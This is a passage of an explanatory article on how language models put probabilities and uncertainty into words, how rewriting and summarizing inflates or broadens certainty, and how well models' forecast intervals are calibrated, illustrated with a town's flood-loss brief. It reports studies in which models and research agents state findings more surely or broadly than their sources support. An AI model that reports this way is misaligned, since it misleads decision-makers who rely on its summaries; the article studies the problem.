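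A brief that calls a $200 million flood loss "unlikely" could therefore suggest to a mayor that no run produced one, although 25 runs did. The experiment doesn't quite show this. Participants chose an outcome to fit the word, and they were right that an amount no model projects is unlikely. A mayor, however, reads a sentence that already states the loss. More direct evidence comes from an earlier computer-game study that Juanchich and colleagues cite, in which people were less likely to evacuate when the warning called a landslide "unlikely" than when it gave "a small probability".

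The wording also affected how well supported a forecast seemed. In an experiment with 802 people, one group guessed that 42 out of 100 scientists would agree that 3°C of warming was "unlikely", and the other guessed that 59 would agree that there was "a small probability" of it. The two groups were about equally concerned, but in a later experiment "unlikely" did lower concern. These results all come from members of the British public reading about climate change, and Juanchich and colleagues call for tests on scientists and policymakers.

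They advise using affirmative phrases such as "a low probability of severe drought" for risks that deserve attention. Both official scales instead use negative terms for most or all of the low end, where the costliest flood losses are. A language model that follows either scale will have the same problem.

### How likely, and how sure

A brief has to express in words both how likely the $1 billion loss is and how uncertain that probability is. The two are easy to confuse in English because "uncertain" can describe either.

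The IPCC rates *confidence* on a separate scale from probability, running from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that confidence is not a probability. They also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" to mean that the probability is unknown, as it is for the two obscure teams that have never met. Authors may leave out the confidence level when it is high or very high, so "very unlikely" with no confidence level in an IPCC report implies solid evidence. If a language model uses the phrase that way for a weakly supported estimate, it makes the estimate seem more certain than it is, at least to readers who know the convention.

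ODNI has a stricter rule that analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, presumably because a hurried reader may merge the two judgments. "We have high confidence that a loss above the reserve is very unlikely" breaks this rule. Professionals also struggle to separate the two. *Confident, likely, or both?*, which examines three IPCC special reports, mentions criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

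### Nine models and two lists of words

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether language models can express both likelihood and uncertainty in words. They imitated a system in which a statistical model produces many estimates of an event's probability and a language model explains them to a user. Each prompt described a situation, such as the risk of catastrophic floods in a region next year, and listed 100 sampled probabilities (0.08, 0.06, 0.12 and so on). The language model had to choose one of the IPCC's seven likelihood terms and one of seven uncertainty terms. The uncertainty terms ranged from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", with "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain" near the middle.

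The samples came from *Beta distributions*, a family of curves between 0 and 1 that can show how plausible each value of a probability is. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues made 100 distributions by combining ten values of the mode, *m*, from 0.05 to 0.95, with ten values of the concentration, *k*, from 50 to 950. A higher *k* means a narrower curve. They used six settings (floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants and the northern lights) and ten levels of randomness in the model's output, and repeated each prompt ten times.

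They didn't grade each answer against a dictionary. The main score measures whether a model's words keep the right order. Take two distributions that received different words. The model earns a point if the stronger word went to the distribution with the higher value, half a point if the values are equal, and nothing if the order is wrong. The points divided by the number of such pairs give the share in the right order. The value is *m* for the likelihood words and *k* for the uncertainty words. A penalty for unused words then lowers the score:

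score = share in the right order × log(words used) / log(7)

The penalty keeps a model from scoring well by using only two words and rarely contradicting itself. Even a model that orders everything perfectly scores at most 0.56 with three words and 0.83 with five.

| Model | Likelihood score | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.11 |
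| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1-7B | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Most models gave fairly consistent answers when the prompt was repeated, and GPT-5.4 always gave the same one. The overall finding of "miscalibrated" mostly describes small models, because six of the nine have 8 billion parameters or fewer. GPT-5.4 was clearly better than the rest on likelihood. It chose distinctly stronger likelihood words as the mode rose, although the prompt never stated the mode, and the setting made little difference. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared its words with published probability ranges and found an average error of 8 percentage points, compared with 24 to 41 points for other models. GPT-5.4 still ranked first when they removed the penalty.

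The score of 0.96 is less reassuring for tail outcomes. The lowest mode in the test is 5%, so the IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely", which means 1% or less, never fits, and neither does "virtually certain". A model that gave every probability the narrowest fitting IPCC term would use five of the seven terms and score 0.83. GPT-5.4 used all seven at least once, so it must have called a probability of about 5% or more "exceptionally unlikely". Doing so raised its score and added only a few points to the average error, but it understates the risk at least fivefold by the IPCC's definition. The test also contains no probabilities as low as the flood town's 3% or 0.5%.

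Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also treat the mode of the distribution as the event's likelihood. The event's probability is actually the mean. If two equally credible estimates put the chance of a flood at 2% and 20%, the chance of a flood is 11%. For these Beta distributions,

mean = *m* + (1 − 2*m*) / *k*

With a mode of 0.05 and *k* = 50, the mean is 0.068. The gap between mode and mean never exceeds 1.8 percentage points in this test, so it hardly affects the ranking. It would matter more if the estimates disagreed more. With the same mode and *k* = 4, the mean is 0.275, and a brief that described the mode would report a chance of more than one in four as one in twenty. Grading such cases by the mode would reward modal overstatement.

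### Why the uncertainty scores are so low

No model scored above 0.40 on uncertainty. None used the whole list, and all mostly chose moderate terms such as "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", no matter how wide the distribution was. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that even GPT-5.4 has no reliable vocabulary for uncertainty about a probability. That may be right, but several features of the test lower the scores.

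All 100 distributions are narrow. Even the widest has a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so roughly 95% of its samples lie within 14 percentage points of the average. "Completely uncertain" would be an odd description of these distributions, but a model's score drops if it avoids the phrase. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge that their score may penalize appropriate restraint.

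The score also ranks distributions by *k*, which doesn't always match their spread. A distribution with a mode of 0.05 and *k* = 50 has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, while one with a mode of 0.55 and *k* = 150 has a standard deviation of 4.0 points. A model that sees only the samples and calls the first more certain is right about the spread but loses credit. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues ranked by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.33 to 0.54. The penalty makes these differences look smaller than they are. If GPT-5.4 used four of the seven words, for example, a score of 0.37 would mean it ordered 52% of the pairs correctly, about the same as guessing, and 0.57 would mean 80%.

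Some of the instructions were also ambiguous, which could account for part of the low score. The sample prompt defines the second quantity as uncertainty in the predicted risk, but all ten versions of the instruction in the paper's appendix refer to the uncertainty of the event, in phrases such as "how uncertain the event is". A model that followed this wording literally would call a 50% chance uncertain and a 95% chance fairly certain, whatever the value of *k*.

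Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also tested putting the true mode and *k* in the prompt, and no model improved on either task. They infer that the models have trouble choosing words, not working out the statistics. This is convincing for likelihood, at least for the weaker models, but less so for uncertainty, because a model that misunderstood the question would still answer the wrong one with better data. Shortening the list to five words for each task didn't help either. GPT-5.4's likelihood score fell to 0.79, and no model scored above 0.24 on uncertainty.

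Even a perfect score on this test would leave most of the work of writing a brief untested. The models picked from fixed lists, so they could not write "3%" or "based on only five runs". Each prompt concerned one event that either happens or doesn't, so the test included no losses of different sizes and no unlikely but very costly outcomes. It also never required a model to decide whether to mention an outcome at all, as the writer of the flood brief must do with the $1 billion loss.

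### How models' words compare with people's

The first comparisons found large gaps between how models and people interpret probability phrases. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) asked models what probability each of 17 phrases conveyed. They compared the answers with those of 123 people, mostly undergraduates, from a 2019 internet survey in the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median differed from people's by 15 percentage points for "likely" and 10 for "unlikely", but GPT-4 matched people on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

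Tang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could turn data into words, as a risk brief requires. They gave it a sample of 20 measurements and asked how likely the next one was to fall in a certain range. GPT-4 did better than chance, but it scored well on one metric by giving the same answer to a series of questions whose probabilities differed. The penalty for unused words is meant to catch this behaviour.

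Newer models interpret probability words more like people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compares the numbers 19 models gave for 11 words with averages from 20 older studies of people. On average, the models put the words in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models' numbers were more symmetrical around 50%. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people.

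Outside the three fixed points, the models gave higher numbers than people did, possibly by a little more for negative words such as "unlikely". If a model uses the words in the same way when it writes, a reader will take its "unlikely" to mean a smaller risk than the one it was used to describe. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The human average is misleading because people split into two groups, one reading "possible" as close to zero and the other as close to 50%. As Kent would have expected, a brief that says only that a loss above the reserve is "possible" therefore tells readers almost nothing about how probable that loss is.

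Petridis and colleagues also asked the models to explain their numbers. This generally made each model's answers more consistent, but it didn't bring them closer to people's, and some small models made obvious mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes rated "impossible" at 50% or 90%. In one answer, gpt-oss-20b rated "almost certain" at 1% because it was estimating how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing.

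Real briefs contain whole sentences, which models read less accurately. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, paid people to rate how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5's scores for the same sentences were typically about 13.5 points from the human average, compared with about 7 for a small model trained on human ratings. Tao and colleagues kept only about a quarter of the 50,000 human ratings after removing those that strayed too far from the norm, so the average hides much of the variation among readers. A model's scores may differ from the average reader's by less than readers' scores differ from each other.

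Language models also add hedges of their own, such as "I think" or "it is likely". In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether a model's confidence is consistent when it uses the same hedge. They measured confidence in a sentence by generating more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted it. GPT-5's average confidence when using a hedge predicted its confidence in new sentences with that hedge with an error of 11 points on the same kind of task and 26 points on other tasks. Most of the 13 models ranked their hedges fairly consistently, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When unhedged sentences were excluded, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39. The study used the models' own answers to questions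 rather than summaries of supplied figures, but someone who reads a model's flood and epidemic briefs still shouldn't assume that "it is likely" reflects the same confidence in both.

### From a number to a word and back

Petridis and colleagues' last test most closely resembles a writer conveying a probability to a reader. They gave a model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that describes it as a probability. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number the phrase stands for. Each model did this five times for each of 30 random numbers. The error is the distance between the original number and the one the model gave back.

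Some error is unavoidable because a limited vocabulary can't reproduce every number. If a model uses *n* evenly spaced phrases, each covers a range of 100/*n* points, and the average distance from a number to the middle of its range is 25/*n* points. A model that always answers 50, whatever the number, has an average error of 25 points.

GPT-5.5 had the smallest error, 4.5 points, against an unavoidable minimum of 1.7. GPT-5.4 was at 5.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 6.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 6.6. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 was at 15.0, and GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B were all between 26 and 28, which is worse than always answering 50. These larger errors matter for automated briefs because a developer who needs thousands of them has a reason to choose a small, cheap model.

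For the leading models, an average error of 4 or 5 points is small in the middle of the scale, where a 62% chance that comes back as 57% would seldom change a decision. But a 3% chance that comes back as 7.5% has more than doubled. The average can't show how often this happens, since only about two of 30 numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 100 would be 5% or lower. The test also uses the same model to put the numbers into words and to turn the words back into numbers. A model could recover its own numbers perfectly from words that people interpret quite differently, so a low error is more relevant when the next reader is another copy of the model, as when one copy drafts a brief and another shortens it.

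## How certainty changes when a model rewrites or summarizes

A language model can now condense an engineer's 60-page flood report into a two-page summary for the town manager and then into one paragraph for the mayor. If the engineer wrote "The levee may fail if March is unusually wet" and the mayor's paragraph reads "The levee fails when March is unusually wet", the mayor would believe something the engineer never concluded, even if every figure were copied correctly.

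Researchers have studied this rewriting step mostly with scientific papers and X-ray reports, which use hedges such as "may" and "suggests". Briefs on simulations contain more numbers, so their error rates may differ.

### Measuring how sure a text sounds

The most detailed test comes from Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They use the term *certainty distortion* for a change in how sure a text sounds after a rewrite that should have kept its meaning. If *c* is the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change for one pair of texts is

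δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(original)

The distortion rate is the share of pairs in which δ isn't zero. Belem and colleagues also count increases and decreases separately. The measure compares the rewrite only with the original. If the engineer was overconfident, a faithful rewrite will be overconfident too and still count as undistorted.

Nobody can observe *c* directly. Older software scores each text on its own, but it gave nearly everything a high score and missed subtle differences. Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts without telling it which was the original. It chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. They ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, because a text's position can affect a model's choice. If the two answers picked different texts, they counted the pair as a tie.

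As a check on GPT-5.4 mini's judgments, 129 people each rated 20 pairs of texts from a set of 240. They agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was about 0.25). The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average person's, compared with 0.34 for a typical participant. The model therefore predicts the average reader's judgment better than a typical reader would, but many readers would disagree with it about any particular pair.

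The method can also find a difference where there is none. In an earlier version with only three possible answers, GPT-5.4 mini reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain. A measured distortion rate near 13% is therefore hard to distinguish from no distortion. Nine of the 13 reported changes were increases, too few to establish a bias. The model identified the direction correctly in 99 of 100 cases edited to lower certainty and 91 of 100 edited to raise it.

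### What happened to single sentences

Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings, once as a paraphrase and once as a sentence for *The New York Times*. They also rewrote 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, once as a paraphrase and once in simple language for a patient. Half of the X-ray sentences expressed uncertainty. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the expressed certainty, and the number of increases for every decrease.

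| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | X-ray: paraphrase | X-ray: simplified | Increases per decrease (science / X-ray) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 / 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 / 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 / 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 / 1.9 |
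| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 / 0.6 |

Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one typical case, the original said that studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make a wound regenerate. Claude Haiku's news version began "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence".

The rates of around 75% include many changes that the scoring model rated as slight. If only the "clearly" more or less certain rewrites count, the rates for news versions fall to between 4.3% and 15.6%, and four of the five models still raise certainty more often than they lower it. For a mayor deciding whether to reinforce a levee, a change from "show" to "demonstrate" probably matters little, so the lower range may be the better guide to harmful errors.

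Some imbalance is unavoidable, because a tentative sentence has more room to gain certainty than to lose it. Belem and colleagues allowed for this by comparing equal-sized groups of the most tentative and the most confident sentences. On the scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the tentative sentences but lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the confident ones. This matters for risk briefs because the rarest outcomes in a report probably come with the most hedging.

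Llama's apparent caution on X-rays may be an artefact of the scoring. When Belem and colleagues repeated the evaluation with one of the older scoring programs, Llama raised certainty in 11.8% of X-ray paraphrases and lowered it in 1.2%. Measured distortion was lower overall with this program, but still higher in science than in radiology.

Larger models were not consistently better. In the news task, the distortion rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% to 69.5% between a smaller and a larger Gemini model. The full GPT-5.4 had a rate of 46.1%, no better than nano's, but it raised certainty in only 15.1% of cases, so it must have lowered it in 31%. A town using this model to write press releases would have to worry more about vagueness than false certainty. On X-ray paraphrases, size made no consistent difference.

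### Rewriting the rewrite

To imitate the rewriting a text goes through as it passes between offices, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared every version with the original. Most of the change in scientific findings came in the first rewrite, but in X-ray sentences, increases in certainty kept accumulating. Claude Haiku had raised certainty in 20% of the X-ray sentences after one rewrite and in 40% after five, while decreases stayed roughly flat for all the models. One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). In later versions the effusions "may be present" and finally "are present".

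If each rewrite had independently inflated 20% of the remaining sentences, with no reversals, the total after five would have been 67%. The first rewrite therefore caused a disproportionate share of the inflation even here. X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedging words as the scientific findings, so later rewrites had more to remove, but Belem and colleagues don't claim this explains the difference.

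Rewriting can also distort facts. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) passed texts through repeated translation and found that small changes in meaning and detail accumulated, often faster when the chain involved more languages or models. The last writer in such a chain may see a fluent text with none of the doubts behind it. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in AI agents that hand work to one another.

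These chains repeated one task and kept the text at a similar length. A real flood report gets shorter at each stage, and different people or models may shorten it, so the 20% and 40% figures are not estimates for a real office.

### Longer texts and broader claims

Belem and colleagues also tested whole documents. The models paraphrased 500 research abstracts and summarized each in one sentence, and they paraphrased and simplified the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. GPT-5.4 mini matched the claims that appeared in both versions and compared their certainty. Between 15% and 25% of the matched claims from abstracts changed in certainty, with 3 to 11 increases for every decrease. In the X-ray reports, only 2% to 5% of the matched sentences changed in certainty.

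These results are weaker evidence than the ones for single sentences. Nobody has checked the matching method against independent human ratings. Belem and colleagues built 160 test pairs for the X-ray version, but they also used them to improve the scoring prompt, and they had no such set for abstracts. The measure also covers only claims that appear in both the original and the rewrite. If a summary of the flood report dropped the $1 billion loss, the omission wouldn't count as certainty distortion.

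A summary can also make a claim broader without making it sound any surer. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarized. They looked for three kinds of *overgeneralization*:

- a statement about particular or counted people becomes a statement about a whole category
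- a result in the past tense moves to the present tense
- a description becomes a recommendation

For the flood town, suppose the source reads "Losses exceeded the reserve in 3% of runs" and the summary reads "The town has a 3% chance of losses above its reserve." The number is the same and neither sentence hedges, but the summary overgeneralizes because it applies a result from a simulation in which the upstream dam always holds to the real river. By contrast, changing "Losses will probably stay below the reserve" to "Losses will stay below the reserve" is false certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that the broader claims they found often kept hedges such as "may" and "suggests", so a test of certainty alone could miss them.

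DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. These percentages are net increases over the source texts. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 46 of DeepSeek's summaries under the simplest prompt (26 more) and 93 of LLaMA's under another prompt (73 more). The most common change was replacing a quantified statement with a general one. For example, one abstract gave the size of four effects of climate disinformation, and ChatGPT's summary said that disinformation "significantly undermines" people's beliefs. Summarizing a flood brief could remove its 3% figure in the same way.

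Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. If half of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, that odds ratio would mean 83% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice as many. The experts were also a demanding comparison, and a university press office might have done worse.

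The coders agreed closely on which conclusions were broad, probably because tense and quantities are easier to identify than degrees of confidence. But the categories include changes that matter little to a reader, such as a summary saying that coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats when the trial found that it "did not".

The Claude models did best in this study, and their summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the worst at preserving certainty in news rewrites. The versions and tasks differ, but the contrast is a good reason not to choose a model for briefs based on only one of these tests.

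Newer systems still make both errors when they combine several sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined seven systems that search for documents and write a report with citations. The paper defines *smoothing* as drawing conclusions that are stronger or broader than the cited documents, taken together, support. A language model collected evidence for and against each main claim, then scored the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant the claim was materially misleading. Depending on the set of questions, the share of claims that reached that level was 23% to 32% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, about half for Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

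In a small human check, two people scored 73 claims, and one of them agreed with 62% of the model's decisions to flag a claim, so the true rates may be lower. One of the recurring errors could occur in a flood brief if one set of runs shows that new pumps reduce losses and another shows that a higher levee does. A model summarizing both sets might write that the pumps and levee together will protect the town, although no run included both.

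### Summaries that make the risk look larger

When a summary raises certainty, it can exaggerate a danger, as when "the levee may fail" becomes "the levee will fail", or hide one, as when "a loss above the reserve is unlikely" becomes "losses will not exceed the reserve". The distortion rate counts both as increases in certainty.

*Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) measures the severity of claims as well as their certainty. It examines how people summarized climate science in all six IPCC assessments between 1990 and 2023. The IPCC's lead authors and member governments shorten a technical summary into a summary for policymakers, which newspapers then report on. The study used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims. At both stages, the claims moved towards the severe end of the source's range but stayed within the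 range that the IPCC accepts. Most of the shift came from emphasizing larger magnitudes, less from the loss of uncertainty, and almost none from picking the worst emissions scenarios.

The shift was modest. Roger Pielke Jr., a long-time critic of the IPCC, gives the figures in his commentary *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* The models scored each pair on a scale from −2 to +2, and claims moved up by 4% to 13% of the maximum between the technical summary and the policymakers' summary. A 13% shift is about 0.26 points, equivalent to about one claim in four moving up one level. Newspapers added another 5% to 9%. Pielke takes this as strong evidence against the view that climate scientists understate their findings, but he calls the results preliminary.

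Three models did the scoring (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Their scores pointed in the same direction, though Gemini's were lower. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one model, but all three could tend to rate vivid wording as severe.

Shifting the emphasis towards the severe end is not necessarily a mistake, because a policymaker has good reason to care about high sea levels, just as the flood town has good reason to care about the $200 million runs. But the summary misleads if it gives the high figure without its probability. People wrote these texts, and it is unclear whether a language model given the same documents would shift the emphasis the same way.

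### Possible causes

Shortening explains at most part of the rise in certainty. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty, possibly because hedges take up words. But news rewrites still raised certainty more than paraphrases did after the researchers controlled for length and similarity of meaning. Among rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of the news versions.

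Shortening a text can also remove a caveat because of its position. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that model-written summaries resemble the beginning of a source slightly more than its middle or end. Average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. This comparison covers content in general, not hedges specifically, but it gives an engineer some reason to avoid putting the dam assumption on the last page.

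*Genre habits* are another possible explanation. Science journalists often drop hedges, and a model trained on their work may do the same when asked for a news story. Belem and colleagues found a distortion rate of 23.9% in human-written news versions of the same findings, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the models. The journalists worked under different conditions, so the comparison isn't fair, but the models did more than reproduce an average journalist's habits. Genre also can't explain why plain paraphrases changed certainty so often.

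The wording of the task may have contributed there. The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, which is hard to follow without replacing "suggests" or "may". The prompts for single X-ray sentences had no such instruction, and the rates for those sentences were lower. But for whole documents, the prompt for paraphrasing X-ray reports had the instruction and the one for abstracts didn't, and the X-ray reports still changed less, so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Belem and colleagues suggest instead that the models had seen similar scientific claims in training but had no prior information about the individual patients, though their experiments don't establish whether this is the reason. In either case, an office that wants to keep its hedges should let the model copy them.

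They also tested whether models strengthen the claims they agree with. They asked each model how much it agreed with each scientific finding and compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, so a model's view of a claim doesn't explain the changes.

*Preference training* is a plausible explanation for changes in certainty, but it is untested for this task. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work on question answering in which a preference for confident wording appeared after such training. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect the same cause, and add that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released as a research preview, overgeneralized less than most of the other new models they tested. One model is weak evidence, and a better test would compare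 a model's rewrites of the same text before and after preference training.

Random word choice is not the main cause of these changes, although the two studies seem to disagree about its effect. A model's *temperature* setting controls how random its word choice is, and at 0 the model picks the most probable word each time. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that distortion rose by 9% to 20% when they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, mostly because certainty increased more often.

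Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. One abstract in Belem and colleagues' collection concluded that vitamin D and exercise "would have positive effects" on body fat in a group of elderly women. Claude Haiku wrote that the programme "significantly reduced" it. This wording expresses more certainty, so it counts as certainty distortion, but it would not count as a broad conclusion because it is in the past tense. The studies also used different models, and one tested summaries of whole abstracts while the other tested rewrites of single sentences. Until someone measures both errors on the same texts, developers shouldn't rely on temperature 0 to prevent false certainty.

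### Instructions that help, and one that backfired

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to preserve certainty. Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another, to their prompts for scientific findings: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the original degree of certainty. With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news versions.

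The instruction about certainty roughly removed the imbalance between increases and decreases in certainty, while the other two instructions left it unchanged. For paraphrases, the three together cut increases from 26.7% to 19.4% of cases, but decreases only from 23.9% to 20.7%. About 40% of individual paraphrases therefore still sounded more or less certain than the original. An average over many briefs could hide these changes because they nearly cancel out, but they matter to a mayor who reads only one brief.

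A general instruction to be accurate can make a model's summaries less accurate. One of Peters and Chin-Yee's prompts, which told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek went from 46 broad summaries in 100 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested the idea. Another possibility is that the prompt produced longer summaries, which would have had more chances to include a broad claim, and one such claim was enough to count against a whole summary. Belem and colleagues saw no similar worsening when they told models not to hallucinate.

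Singha Roy and colleagues got better results by combining instructions with access to the sources. Two of their systems worked mostly from short excerpts when they searched the web. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues then supplied the full documents, instructions to match each claim to the strength of its evidence, or both. The table gives the share of claims that scored 3 or more.

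| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

A model can't restore a caveat it never received, and receiving it doesn't help much unless the model is also told that caveats matter. Providing both full documents and instructions worked better here than Belem and colleagues' instructions did, even though their models always had the full source sentence. This may be partly because Belem and colleagues counted slight changes, while Singha Roy and colleagues counted only material ones. The reports written with both were also 30% to 40% longer, so if the mayor's paragraph has a fixed length, some of those caveats would have to be cut again.

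## Tails in the forecasts that models make themselves

A language model that writes a brief can add its own forecast. In a flood brief, it might write that next year's losses will probably exceed the simulated ones because springs are getting wetter. Some developers also use language models inside the simulation, so the runs depend on what a model generates.

A *reporting error* is a difference between the brief and the distribution it describes. If losses exceed the town's reserve in 3% of the runs and the brief gives 1%, the brief contains a reporting error, even if 1% later proves closer to the true probability. A *forecasting error* is a difference between a forecast and what happens. A brief that gives 3% has no reporting error, but the forecast is still wrong if the upstream dam is about to fail. Anyone who has the runs can check a brief for reporting errors. Finding forecasting errors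 requires observed outcomes, and a great many of them for a loss that occurs once in 200 years.

Language models that read figures accurately can still forecast badly from them. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested both skills with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Language models received a long structured report on the state of each of 11 games between computer players at turn 60. Nine models made almost no mistakes on questions about that turn, but their average error on numerical forecasts was almost five times as large 210 turns ahead as it was 30 turns ahead.

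A model's own judgment can also improve a forecast. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) combined a language model with a statistical forecast on 520 questions about economic data, armed conflict and similar subjects. The combination had a Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened) of 0.169, against 0.174 for the statistical forecast alone, an improvement of less than 3%. The questions were about whether a quantity would cross a threshold, so the improvement may not extend to forecasts of how large extreme outcomes will be.

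### How often stated intervals contain the outcome

If a model adds its own 90% interval to a brief, the outcome should fall inside such intervals nine times in ten. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this for 11 models on 1,000 numerical questions whose answers appeared in news articles between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 earlier articles before giving an interval.

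None of the models' 90% intervals contained the answer 90% of the time. The rate was 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76.4% for Grok 4, 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, the lowest. Even the best model's intervals missed the answer about twice as often as they should have, and the worst model's missed it almost four times as often.

The true shortfall for pure forecasts may be larger, because a model could find answers to questions like one in the sample by searching, which should have made good coverage easier. That question asks how much annual climate finance developed nations have agreed to provide by 2035, a figure governments settled in November 2024.

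The models gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off, but the ranges were still too narrow. More reasoning raised coverage by 2 to 7 percentage points for three of the four models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at different reasoning settings, while GPT-5.1 did best at the medium setting. Most models' coverage exceeded 80% for answers between 1 and 10 but fell below 65% for answers above 100,000. Asking for flood losses in millions of dollars instead of dollars might therefore improve coverage, but nobody has tested this.

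Forecast intervals can be less reliable on narrower tasks. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), 80% intervals for the results of machine-learning experiments contained only 46% to 54% of the outcomes, depending on how much background the forecaster received. The fullest background made the intervals about 21% wider than a short description did, with no sign of better coverage. A wide range in a brief therefore doesn't prove that the forecast was cautious.

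When an experiment's result changed by at least 0.01, coverage was only 24% to 31%. This figure exaggerates the problem, because even a well-calibrated forecaster would do worse on outcomes selected for being large. But decision-makers often need to know about large changes.

### Growth that reverses

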